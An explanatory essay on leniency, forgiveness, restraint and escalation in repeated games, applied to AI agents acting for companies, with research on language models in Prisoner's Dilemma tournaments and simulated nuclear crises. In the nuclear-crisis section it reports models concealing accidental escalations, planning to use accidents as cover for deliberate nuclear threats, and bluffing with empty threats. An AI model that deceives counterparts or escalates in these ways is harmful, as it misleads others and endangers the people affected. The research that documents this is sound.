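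People also react more strongly to bad treatment than to good. Scientific American's *How Conflicts Escalate* reports research at the University of Chicago in which people retaliated against selfishness more than they rewarded generosity, even when the slight was an illusion.

### Leniency, forgiveness and proportionate response

Leniency means waiting for more than one wrong before retaliating. The rule tit-for-two-tats, for example, defects only after its counterpart has defected twice in a row, so a single mistake provokes no retaliation. With a 1% error rate, a given agent makes two mistakes in a row only about once in 10,000 rounds. Even then, the counterpart retaliates with a single defection, which the first agent tolerates under the same rule, and both return to cooperating.

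A selfish counterpart can exploit this leniency by defecting every other round. It alternates between earning 5 and 3, averaging 4, while the lenient agent averages 1.5. A permanent defector does much less damage because the agent tolerates only two defections before defecting too. No counterpart can push tit-for-two-tats more than 2 points below its guaranteed total, so its exploitability is low even though a counterpart can gain by cheating it.

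Forgiveness means returning to cooperation after a wrong without punishing it in full. The standard example is generous tit-for-tat, which responds to a defection by cooperating with probability g and otherwise retaliating. Because it forgives at random, a counterpart cannot predict which defections will go unpunished. A moderate g gives selfish counterparts no reason to cheat, but against a permanent defector the strategy loses an average of g points a round for as long as the game lasts.

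An agent can also be lenient without being forgiving, for instance if it overlooks one defection but never cooperates again after two in a row.

Proportionality limits the size of each retaliation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma all defections are the same size, but the carrier's agent can choose between blocking one account and disabling a whole data centre. Suppose an accident does $100 of damage and each side then answers with 70% of the harm it last suffered. The damage runs $100, $70, $49 and so on, and the total approaches $333. If each side returned the full amount, the total would grow without limit. Proportionality therefore stops a spiral only if each response does somewhat less harm than the last one actually did, and the finger-pressing experiment suggests that the parties will misjudge this. An agent may also rule out some responses altogether, which matters most in a crisis.

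### How generous an agent can afford to be

Molander found that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage noise does to tit-for-tat without exposing the player to exploitation. In a game with no foreseeable end, the limit on that generosity depends on how much a counterpart who wants the highest possible average payoff for itself would gain by cheating.

It might defect in every round. The agent forgives with probability g, which gives the counterpart T, and otherwise retaliates, which gives it P. The counterpart averages P + g(T − P), and this is no better than the R it would get by cooperating if

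g ≤ (R − P) / (T − P).

It might also defect once and go back to cooperating. That gains it T − R at once. In the next round the agent retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the counterpart then gets S instead of R. The expected loss is (1 − g)(R − S), which is at least as large as the gain if

g ≤ 1 − (T − R) / (R − S).

The agent responds only to the counterpart's last move, so no other pattern of defection does better than these. The agent can therefore set g, the share of defections it forgives, as high as the smaller of the two values. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the values are 1/2 and 1/3, so it can forgive up to a third of defections. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found the same level in 1992 when they simulated how such rules evolve.

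If each round is followed by another only with probability w, the game may end before the counterpart is punished, and the second condition becomes g ≤ 1 − (T − R) / [w(R − S)]. At w = 0.9, the agent can forgive up to about 26% of defections. At w = 2/3, it can't forgive any, and below that even strict tit-for-tat fails to deter cheating.

"Without exploitation" here means that a counterpart who pursues its own payoff gains nothing by defecting. Some counterparts will defect anyway, because they are badly designed, misjudge the agent or want to hurt it. Over 100 rounds against a permanent defector, an agent with g = 1/3 scores about 34 points below its guaranteed payoff, while strict tit-for-tat scores 1 point below.

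### What generosity costs and what it buys

The argument about chains also gives the payoff of two generous players. Let c be the long-run probability that a player cooperates. A player intends to cooperate if its counterpart just cooperated or if it forgives a defection, and errors then flip the intended move with probability e, so

c = e + (1 − 2e) × [c + g(1 − c)].

With e = 0.01 and g = 1/3, this gives c = 0.971. The table shows results for several levels of generosity at the same error rate. The last column leaves out the small effect of errors.

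| Generosity (g) | Rounds in which each player cooperates | Average payoff when both follow the rule | Loss per round to a permanent defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 2.91 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 95% | 2.95 | 0.20 |
| 1/3 | 97% | 2.97 | 0.33 |

Let q be the share of permanent defectors among the agent's counterparts, and suppose that all the others follow the same rule as the agent. Moving from strict tit-for-tat to g = 1/3 gains 0.72 points a round with each of the others and loses 0.33 with each defector. It pays if

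(1 − q) × 0.72 > q × 0.33,

which holds as long as fewer than about 69% of counterparts are defectors.

Forgiving one defection in ten secures 0.66 points of this 0.72-point gain. Raising that to one in three adds 0.06 points with cooperative counterparts but loses another 0.23 with defectors, so it is worthwhile only if fewer than about one counterpart in five is a defector. Forgiving more is easier to justify when errors are more frequent. At an error rate of 5%, the same increase is worthwhile until nearly half of all counterparts are defectors.

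These thresholds assume long games, errors that occur independently at a known rate, and an agent that neither leaves a defector nor learns from the defector's record. An agent that lowered g as its losses to a particular counterpart grew would do better and would limit how much it could be exploited.

The thresholds also assume that the other cooperators are as generous as the agent. If they play strict tit-for-tat, a single generous agent still raises its own average with them from 2.25 to 2.92, and the 69% threshold drops only to 67%. But if they already forgive a third of all defections, they repair the errors without the agent's help, and it averages 2.97 with them whether or not it forgives. Its own generosity then gains it almost nothing and becomes a losing policy if even one counterpart in 500 is a defector. Each principal would therefore prefer to leave the forgiving to everyone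 else's agents, although all of them lose if nobody forgives. A developer whose model acts for both sides has a stronger reason to make it generous than any one of its customers does.

### Apologising instead of forgiving

With generosity, the injured side absorbs the loss from a mistake, but the side that made the mistake can absorb it instead. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares generosity with two alternatives, contrition and Pavlov.

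A contrite tit-for-tat player who defects by accident accepts the retaliation that follows and does not retaliate in turn. In the table of echoes above, a contrite carrier would have cooperated in round 4, and the exchange would have ended after one defection from each side. A permanent defector gains nothing from contrition, because the player withholds retaliation only after its own mistakes.

Pavlov repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a 1 or 0. If one of two Pavlov players defects by accident, both defect in the next round, both receive a 1, and both return to cooperation. Against a permanent defector, however, Pavlov alternates between cooperating and defecting and loses half a point a round on average, more than generous tit-for-tat does.

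In tournaments and simulations, Wu and Axelrod found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even more quickly.

Contrition only works if the agent knows that it made a mistake. The carrier's agent believes it saw a theft, so it sees no reason for contrition until someone shows it that the traffic was a backup. Generosity doesn't require this knowledge, so it is the more robust remedy for false alarms, while contrition is better suited to an agent whose own commands misfire.

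### How people play when moves can go wrong

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) studied how 384 people in a Harvard laboratory dealt with errors in a repeated game. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing with the same partner. In the main version, a computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw their partner's move only after any reversal, so they could not tell an accident from a betrayal.

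In the games behind the following results, a player who cooperated lost 2 points and the partner gained 8. "Lenient" is the share of players who kept cooperating right after their partner's first defection. "Forgiving" is the share of cases in which a player who had been punishing a partner went back to cooperating. This is a slightly broader sense of the word than the one above.

| Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Lenient | Forgiving |
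|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Errors made people much more patient. Many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. At an error rate of 1 in 16, people cooperated about as much as they did without errors. They were less lenient and forgiving at 1 in 8 than at 1 in 16, which surprised the researchers.

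Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which rules people had followed and simulated what each rule would earn against that mix of players. With an error rate of 1 in 8, tit-for-two-tats earned 29.7 points a game and strict tit-for-tat earned 29.0. A rule that stopped cooperating for good after one defection earned 24.0, and always defecting earned 21.0. Pavlov would have earned 25.4, but the researchers found no evidence that anyone used it. When cooperation was worth much less, always defecting did best.

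The scores of tit-for-two-tats and tit-for-tat differ by only about 2%, which fits the calculation in the previous part. Most of these players were already lenient, so a player gained little by being lenient too, but never forgiving still lowered its score substantially.

A rule that defected in the first round and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any rule people used, because lenient partners would have overlooked the opening defection. Nobody seems to have tried it. Designers of AI agents shouldn't count on such exploits going unused, since small models have already learned through reinforcement learning to exploit cooperative ones within a few hundred training steps.

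About a sixth of the players in these games defected in more than 85% of rounds, although this cost them money. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these players never learned what cooperation would have earned, because they hardly ever tried it. Kindness doesn't explain who was lenient, since how much money players gave a stranger in a separate task did not predict their leniency. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, records a successful repeat of the experiment in 2016.

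### How language models respond to betrayal

Language models differ widely in how they respond to a defection. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The language models they entered were small commercial ones that newer models have since replaced. After each phase, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. The last tournament began with four copies each of three language models, a statistical rule that tried to identify its counterpart's strategy, and a player that moved at random. Each round had a 10% chance of being the last.

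| Model | Cooperated after being exploited | Cooperated after mutual defection | Copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 40% | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 16% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 15% | 6 |

Generous tit-for-tat could safely forgive up to about 26% of defections in such a game, and two of the models forgave far more than that after being exploited. The comparison isn't exact, because the models' choices also depended on their own last move. If they kept to the rates in the table, a permanent defector would average about 3.1 points a round against Claude 3 Haiku, slightly more than it would get by cooperating. Against GPT-4o mini it would average only 1.9, because that model rarely cooperated again once both sides had defected.

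The same model can forgive much more in one setting than in another. GPT-4o mini cooperated after 47% of betrayals in this tournament but after only 16% in an earlier one, where most of its opponents followed fixed rules. When the experimenters kept putting a random player back into the population, GPT-4o mini forgave 23% of betrayals, and Gemini's rate rose from 3% to 11%. Like the people in the Harvard experiment, both models forgave more when some of the defections around them were random.

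GPT-4o mini did not adjust when forgiveness became useless. In a tournament where each round had a 75% chance of being the last, players could punish cheating too rarely to deter it, whatever their level of generosity. Gemini cooperated in 2% of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 96%, and all copies of GPT-4o mini had been eliminated by the third of five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

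In 2026 experiments by Jung and colleagues, the three reasoning models tested cooperated on average 49 percentage points less after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. With the reminder to consider the whole game, the drop for Qwen3-8B was about 90 points, so it forgave at most one betrayal in ten. Whether two such agents could recover from an accidental betrayal depends on the exact rate. They would recover quickly if they forgave 10% of betrayals, but would keep retaliating if they forgave none.

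Jung and colleagues also tested whether a few patient agents can make the rest of a group more cooperative. Five copies of one model played each other repeatedly but could not recognise earlier partners. In some groups, two copies were told to keep cooperating and resist retaliating. The other three then cooperated more if the model was a reasoning model and somewhat less if it was instruction-tuned. Depending on the model, patience in some agents may therefore encourage others to cooperate or to take advantage of it.

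When a counterpart took more than its share, the Gemini agents in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* retaliated roughly in proportion, but their goodwill dropped abruptly. In a mathematical model fitted to their behaviour, the weight they gave to other players' profits fell to nearly zero right after the deviation. A separate term, which penalised differences between the players' moves, grew in proportion to the deviation and shrank when the counterpart made a concession. The agents may have reacted this way partly because the prompt for one of the games told them to punish exploitation.

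*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), by researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere, examines how a model comes to classify its counterpart as hostile. The researchers had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed strategies, with only the last ten rounds visible to it. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, they measured which strategy it attributed to its opponent and whether it was about to defect.

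Against tit-for-tat, the model misidentified its counterpart in almost half of all rounds. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a permanent defector and retaliated when it should have cooperated. In 95% of the rounds it got wrong, it had considered the right answer earlier and dropped it. It also expressed less doubt as the game went on, whether or not it was right.

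Some of these errors were unavoidable. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat and a permanent defector have the same record, and the only way to tell them apart is to cooperate and see what happens. Forgiveness is therefore also useful as a test. One cooperative move loses a point against a permanent defector, but against a tit-for-tat player it restores cooperation and gains 2 points in every later round. With ten rounds left after the test, it is worth making if there is more than a 5% chance that the counterpart would respond by cooperating. The stubborn defectors at Harvard and the model in this study both tested too rarely.

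### What two-move games leave out

The Cooperative AI Foundation thinks developers would learn little about deployed agents from more experiments of this kind. It cites the problems of familiar games and sensitivity to wording, and adds that results from very simple games don't carry over to complex situations, while in complex games it is hard to tell whether an agent failed to cooperate because it was unwilling or because it reasoned badly. The foundation recommends measuring individual properties, such as how well an agent judges whether others are trustworthy, and using simulated games to check predictions based on those measurements.

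The assumption that errors are independent is particularly doubtful for AI agents. If the carrier's detector mistakes a backup for theft on Monday, it will probably make the same mistake on Tuesday. An agent that waits for two wrongs before retaliating would then retaliate on Tuesday, even though the second alarm added almost no new evidence. Copies of a model also tend to share errors, so asking one copy to check another's judgement helps less than it seems to. Leniency should therefore depend on evidence from separate sources, such as the warehouse's own records, rather than on the number of alarms.

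The carrier's agent also has two options that the games leave out. It can ask the warehouse's agent for an explanation, although a thief would lie. It can also change its passwords, as Hugging Face did. This does not harm an innocent partner, so the agent can often protect itself before deciding whether to forgive.

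## Restraint, and the objection that it invites attack

An agent that can protect itself without harming anyone can also decide in advance to do no more than that. It shows restraint when it rules out certain harmful responses, or limits their size, and keeps to that limit however strong the provocation. For instance, the carrier could forbid its agent to interfere with any machine outside its own network.

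A restrained agent does not have to forgive an attacker or surrender to it. It can permanently cut its link to the attacker, demand compensation and sue, without returning to cooperation. It can also refuse every demand without ever counter-attacking.

How much more exploitable restraint makes an agent depends on which responses the agent keeps. If the carrier can always cut the link and operate alone, banning counter-attacks does not lower its guaranteed payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, defecting is the only way to protect oneself or punish the other player, so an agent that ruled it out would have no defence.

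Outside that game, protection and punishment are usually separate, and either can deter. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe deterrence as convincing would-be attackers that an attack will probably fail or that its consequences will be unacceptable. A restrained agent gives up some of its power to impose consequences, but it can still make attacks fail. Whether that is enough to deter an attack depends on what the counterpart wants and who else is watching.

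### Frightened and predatory counterparts

MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarises two opposite ways in which states blunder into war, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1976. In the spiral model, one side punishes the other, believing this will improve its behaviour. The other side feels angry or threatened and becomes more aggressive. The punisher concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder, until two parties with minor differences are close to war.

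In the deterrence model, one side makes concessions because it believes they will satisfy the other. The other side concludes that threats work and demands more. When the conceding side finally sets a limit, the other side doesn't believe the warning and goes past it. Restraint calms a frightened counterpart but encourages a predatory one, so a policy that reduces the risk of conflict under one model increases it under the other.

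Spirals are hard for the parties involved to notice. According to the handout, one explanation is that states underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is, believe circumstances forced them into it, and assume the other side knows this. The other side's anger then looks like malice, just as retaliation for a false alarm looks unprovoked to the agent that raised it.

A spiral can also begin with contempt, when one side bullies another because it expects no resistance. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, such spirals develop slowly or not at all, because the bully knows it is doing harm and a firm reply shows it that the victim will resist. If the other side is acting out of fear instead, a firm reply only confirms that fear.

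The handout lists several factors that help show which model applies. Concessions are riskier if the counterpart knowingly wants more than it admits, because it will then take them as weakness. They are less risky if its demand is legitimate, or if it sincerely believes so. A strong counterpart is more likely than a weak one to think its threats produced the concession. It also matters whether the concession makes the counterpart more powerful. The carrier loses little by overlooking the copying of an old delivery schedule, but a thief who keeps stolen administrator passwords can take more next time.

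Even with these signs, people have often guessed wrong. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, notes that both overestimates and underestimates of hostility have led to war. The British politicians who made concessions to Hitler misread him completely, and if Britain and France had understood him, they would have fought earlier, when the balance of forces favoured them. Jervis thinks it is still uncertain whether Britain judged Germany's intentions correctly before the First World War. An agent in a crisis will know less than historians do, so it has to work with probabilities.

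Suppose the warehouse's agent is either frightened and will stop once it feels safe, or predatory and will take whatever it can. The table shows what the carrier should expect to lose in each case.

| | Counterpart is frightened | Counterpart is predatory |
|---|---|---|
| **Carrier's agent is firm** | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| **Carrier's agent is restrained** | $20,000 | $200,000 |

Restraint saves $280,000 if the counterpart is frightened and loses an extra $150,000 if it is predatory. It is the better policy if the probability of a predatory counterpart is below 280/(280 + 150), or about 65%. If a feud with a frightened counterpart would cost only $100,000, the threshold falls to about 35%. Two principals who agree on how likely a counterpart is to be predatory can therefore be right to give their agents different instructions, because a feud may cost one more than the other.

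### Gestures that reveal intentions

The agent can also try to learn which kind of counterpart it faces. In the early 1960s the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to do this, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side announces a small concession and carries it out without waiting for a promise in return. If the other side reciprocates, the next concession is larger. The side that began keeps enough strength to defend itself throughout.

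A friendly message proves little, because an untrustworthy player can send one too. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) concludes that risky gestures can reassure if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains a later version of Kydd's model, in which two kinds of player earn the following payoffs.

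| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign player cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **Benign player defects** | 1 | 0 |
| **Hostile player cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **Hostile player defects** | 2 | 0 |

Benign and hostile players lose equally when a counterpart exploits them, but only hostile players gain by exploiting others. In a single-round game, a benign player should cooperate only if it thinks its counterpart is more than 50% likely to be benign. Two benign players who trust each other less than that will both defect and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

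A smaller round played first can solve this problem. Let x be the first round's stakes relative to the main round's, and let b be the probability that a player is benign. A hostile player that pretends to be benign in the first round gives up x points, whatever its counterpart does. In return, it can exploit a benign counterpart in the main round, which gains it 2b points on average. A hostile player therefore gains nothing by pretending if x is at least 2b.

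The first round must not be too large either, or benign players won't risk it. If b is below 1/2, cooperating in that round costs a benign player x(1 − 2b) on average, and it gains 2b by making cooperation possible later. Cooperation in the first round therefore separates the two kinds of player if

2b ≤ x ≤ 2b / (1 − 2b).

If a third of players are benign, the first round should be between two-thirds and twice the size of the main round. If only a tenth are, it should be between 20% and 25% of the size of the main round. Some suitable size always exists, but when distrust is deep, the first round must be small and there is little room for error. The carrier might reopen its link to just one of the company's ten warehouses, which would be enough to tempt a thief but would limit the damage a thief could do.

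Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all students, who played for money with a new random partner each time. Players knew the probability that their partner was benign, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The stakes of the first round ranged from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second.

The basic mechanism worked, since the share of first-round cooperators who were benign rose from less than 60% when that round was smallest to nearly 85% when it was largest. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first was medium-sized.

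However, distrust reduced cooperation far more than the model predicts. When only a third of players were benign, between 60% and 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even when the first round was medium-sized. An agent whose first friendly gesture is not returned should therefore not conclude that its counterpart is hostile. It may need to try again, and its principal should allow for the losses from several attempts.

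### The reputation objection

The discussion so far has considered only a single counterpart. The reputation objection is that restraint toward one attacker may encourage others. If the carrier lets one thief go unpunished, other companies may decide that they can steal from it too, and the carrier could then suffer many losses instead of the one that looked affordable.

The standard version of this argument is the chain-store game, which *Rational Appeasement* (Treisman, 2004) traces to the economist Reinhard Selten. A chain has a shop in each of several towns, and a competitor in each town decides in turn whether to open one too. If one does, the chain can either share the market or start a price war, which costs it more.

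Selten showed that the threat of a price war fails to deter competitors if everyone knows the chain's payoffs. In the last town, the chain has nobody left to deter, so it shares the market with the competitor that enters. The competitor in the second-to-last town knows that a price war there wouldn't change this, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights. Selten called this a paradox because real chains would fight to discourage others.

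In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, resolved the paradox by assuming that competitors are unsure what the chain wants. If they see even a small chance that it enjoys price wars, a chain that dislikes them can fight early on to hide its dislike. Once it gives in, competitors know that it dislikes price wars, and all the remaining ones enter.

For this argument to count against restraint, all of the following must hold:

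- More potential attackers will come after the present one.
- They can see how the agent responded.
- They are unsure how willing it is to fight, and treat its response as evidence.
- Its willingness to fight in this dispute is a good guide to its willingness in the next.
- Fighting now leaves it able to fight again.

Many AI agents will constantly meet new counterparts, so they will rarely lack potential attackers. Whether those attackers can see how an agent responds varies widely. If the carrier's agent closes a hole and settles with the warehouse company in private, other potential attackers learn nothing. On a public platform, or where attackers share information, they may find out within minutes.

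Evidence from states casts doubt on the idea that one retreat predicts the next. The United States fought in Vietnam largely because it feared that a defeat would spread Communism across the region and make the country look irresolute elsewhere. Jervis judges in retrospect that neither happened. He also finds it striking how little each side in the Cold War suffered after retreats it had thought damaging and dangerous. Treisman reports that researchers have found only sketchy evidence that others judge a state irresolute because it declined to fight.

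Sartori (2016), in *International Reputation with Changing Resolve*, offers an explanation. When a state's willingness to fight is very likely to change between disputes, later challengers learn little from its past conduct, so it gains no reputation that affects them. Some chance of change has the opposite effect, though, because a state that expects to be less willing to fight later has a reason to build a reputation now.

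AI agents that share a model are less protected by variation in how agents respond, because an attacker who finds that one copy never retaliates learns that the others are likely to behave the same way. A government that yields over one border can plausibly claim that the next border matters more, but a software agent can plausibly make that claim only if its policy depends on what is at stake and others can see that it does.

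### Yielding in order to deter later attacks

Treisman answers the objection by arguing that appeasement can strengthen deterrence when resources are limited, because it preserves an agent's ability to fight again. He defines appeasement as making unilateral concessions to a challenger in the hope of avoiding or delaying conflict. An agent that only refrains from counter-attacking concedes less than this, so he is defending a policy harder to justify than restraint.

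Suppose two customers each owe the carrier $15,000, and each in turn decides whether to pay. A lawsuit costs each side $10,000. A strong carrier wins the whole debt in court and a weak one wins nothing. The customers can't tell which kind they face, but they think there is a 75% chance that it is strong.

If the carrier can sue as often as it likes, the reputation argument works. A weak carrier would sue the first customer to look strong, because losing $10,000 in court would secure $15,000 from the second. It wouldn't sue the second, since there are no more customers to deter. The second customer therefore faces a 75% chance of losing $25,000, or $18,750 on average, and prefers to pay $15,000. The first customer expects either kind of carrier to sue, so also pays.

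Now suppose the first lawsuit exhausts the carrier's lawyers, so that even a strong carrier would win only $7,500 from the second customer. Suing would cost $10,000, so the second customer knows the carrier won't sue and refuses to pay. A strong carrier that sues the first customer therefore ends up with $5,000 in total. If it lets the first customer off, its lawyers are still fresh, so the second customer pays and it ends up with $15,000. Since even a strong carrier would do this, letting the first customer off is not a sign of weakness.

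The same result holds more generally. Let s be the amount at stake, k the cost of a fight, h the probability that the agent is strong, and m the number by which the first fight divides the winnings from the second. Consistently fighting the first challenger for the sake of reputation can work only if

m × k ≤ s ≤ m × k × h / (m − h).

When m is 2 or more, no amount satisfies both conditions, however good the agent's reputation. Yielding to the first challenger and deterring the second can work if s is at least k and no more than the smaller of 2 × m × k and k × h/(1 − h). In the example, this covers debts from $10,000 to $30,000.

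The upper limit falls below k if h is less than 1/2, so yielding deters the second challenger only if that challenger already thinks the agent is more likely to be strong than weak. An agent with a good record can yield without inviting a second challenge, but a newly deployed one may not be able to. The first challenger always keeps its gains, since it knows the agent will yield.

Treisman illustrates the argument with two empires. The first is Britain, which gave way to the United States between 1895 and 1902 over a border in South America, a canal in Central America and the border of Alaska. Britain was short of troops, particularly during the Boer War, and thought France and Russia were more dangerous. If yielding had ruined Britain's reputation, France should have stood firm when French and British forces met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898. But Britain mobilised its navy and France backed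 down.

Spain did the opposite under Philip IV and treated each crisis as a test of its prestige. While it fought over an Italian succession, funding for its army in the Netherlands dropped from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. This show of resolve did not deter the Dutch, who captured Spain's treasure fleet in 1628 and part of Brazil in 1630. By 1640 Spain could not prevent revolts in Catalonia and Portugal. Treisman does not offer the two cases as a test, and they cannot show how often yielding succeeds.

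Treisman's argument has limits that matter for AI agents. Yielding is pointless against a challenger that wants to destroy the agent in one move, because the agent would have nothing left to save. The argument is also much weaker when fighting uses few resources or when the winner gains strength from its victory. Software that can block or counter-attack a thousand intruders automatically may be as strong after the first fight as before it. But the carrier would run out of other resources, such as money for lawsuits, staff attention and the patience of partners whose machines its agent had disabled by mistake. Treisman's reply applies to an AI agent to the extent that its fights use up such resources.

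### Restraint in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how language models treat a restrained opponent. Payne had three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself.

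In each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved simultaneously, then saw each other's choices. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. The player who took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression, and a large enough territorial lead ended the game.

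Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a player chose a nuclear action, even just a threat, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. Only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the player with more territory won. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

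| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did. Its opponents came to trust this, so they escalated, expecting no forceful reply. Its larger nuclear arsenal did not deter them because they did not believe GPT-5.2 would use it. The deterrence model describes this pattern.

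The same restraint kept the peace when the model played against a copy of itself. Payne ran one crisis scenario, a territorial dispute watched by allies, with three different pairs of players.

| Players | Most extreme action | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | Threat to destroy major cities | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | Nuclear strike on a military base | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | Statement that nuclear use was under consideration | 40 |

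The two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns, and one of them slowly lost a little territory. Claude's game against itself, in a different crisis, ended after seven turns. Each copy of Claude took the other's threats seriously and escalated in response. Being believable did not keep the peace by itself, because what the players believed about each other also mattered.

Nuclear threats rarely made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear actions, a count that includes threats and demonstrations. Payne gives two figures for actual nuclear strikes, 18% and 14%. We can't tell whether the threats helped or did harm without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after milder actions.

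No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, not even a symbolic gesture. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. When the models de-escalated, they did so only by using less force than before.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions invited the models to consider telling their opponents about accidents, but none did, and opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Some models planned to exploit the confusion. Claude, for example, reasoned that an accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. An admission might have stopped a spiral of retaliation with little sacrifice, much as contrition does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the opponent would have had to decide whether to believe it.

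GPT-5.2 was much less restrained in games with a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in all of them, compared with 17% of open-ended games, and won most of the deadline games. Opponents that had adapted to its caution did not predict the change. In one game, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on the nineteenth. A developer who had tested the model only without time pressure would have thought it far more peaceful than it was.

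In two games, GPT-5.2 chose an action short of all-out nuclear war, a final warning in one and a series of limited strikes in the other, but accidents escalated both into all-out nuclear attacks on cities. A cap on an agent's responses should therefore sit well below the level that the agent must never reach, so that an error in carrying out an order can't raise the response to that level.

These results are weaker evidence against restraint than the win rates suggest. The scoring rewarded whichever player was more aggressive, and one side's gain in territory was always the other's loss. Two players who kept the peace for 40 turns earned nothing for it. A principal who cared about avoiding a nuclear war would have rated GPT-5.2's game against itself as the best result in the table above, but Payne scored it as a stalemate.

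The instructions also discouraged concessions. In one scenario, the models read that backing down would cause allies to defect, and in another, that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. They may have refused to concede partly because they were following instructions. There were only 21 games, and the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so chance and the details of each crisis may explain some of the differences between models. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

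GPT-5.2's losses also can't be attributed to restraint alone, because it bluffed as well. It issued 241 conditional threats, seven times as many as Claude, and seldom followed them with matching action. Opponents could therefore learn both that its threats were empty and that its responses were mild. An agent that announced a narrow set of responses and reliably used them might have done better, but Payne's games did not include one. Whether an agent should carry out a threat that has already failed to deter is a separate question.

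Opponents noticed the restraint and planned around it, and that finding does carry over. In private notes, Claude described GPT-5.2 as a player who had repeatedly bluffed and backed down, and Claude then took more. A designer should assume that capable counterparts will look for such limits and test them.

### Steering language models away from escalation

Developers can make models somewhat more restrained with little effort. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) builds on an earlier wargame by Rivera and colleagues, in which all five language models tested tended to escalate. In the wargame, eight fictional nations, all run by the same model, respond to one another over 14 simulated days. Each day they choose from 27 kinds of action, each with an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear attacks.

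Elbaum and Panter used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain. They tried two kinds of change: lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and adding fewer than 50 words to the instructions. They ran each version ten times.

| Change | Reduction in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature lowered from 1.0 to 0.5 | 38% |
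| Temperature lowered from 1.0 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Added a summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Asked for private thoughts on balancing goals and risks | 28% |
| Asked for private thoughts on how to de-escalate | 57% |

A request to think about de-escalation before acting reduced escalation much more than facts about escalation, which made little difference. With that request, none of the ten runs had a nuclear attack. Nations still escalated over the 14 days, but they finished about 40% below the original level.

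Elbaum and Panter's experiment is too narrow to support their conclusion that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. It covered one small model and did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so it cannot show how much the added restraint held them back. All eight nations also received the same change, which left no aggressive player to exploit the others. GPT-5.2 kept the peace under similar conditions, when it played against itself, but lost to every other opponent. A fairer test would pit restrained agents against unrestrained ones and count the losses on both sides.

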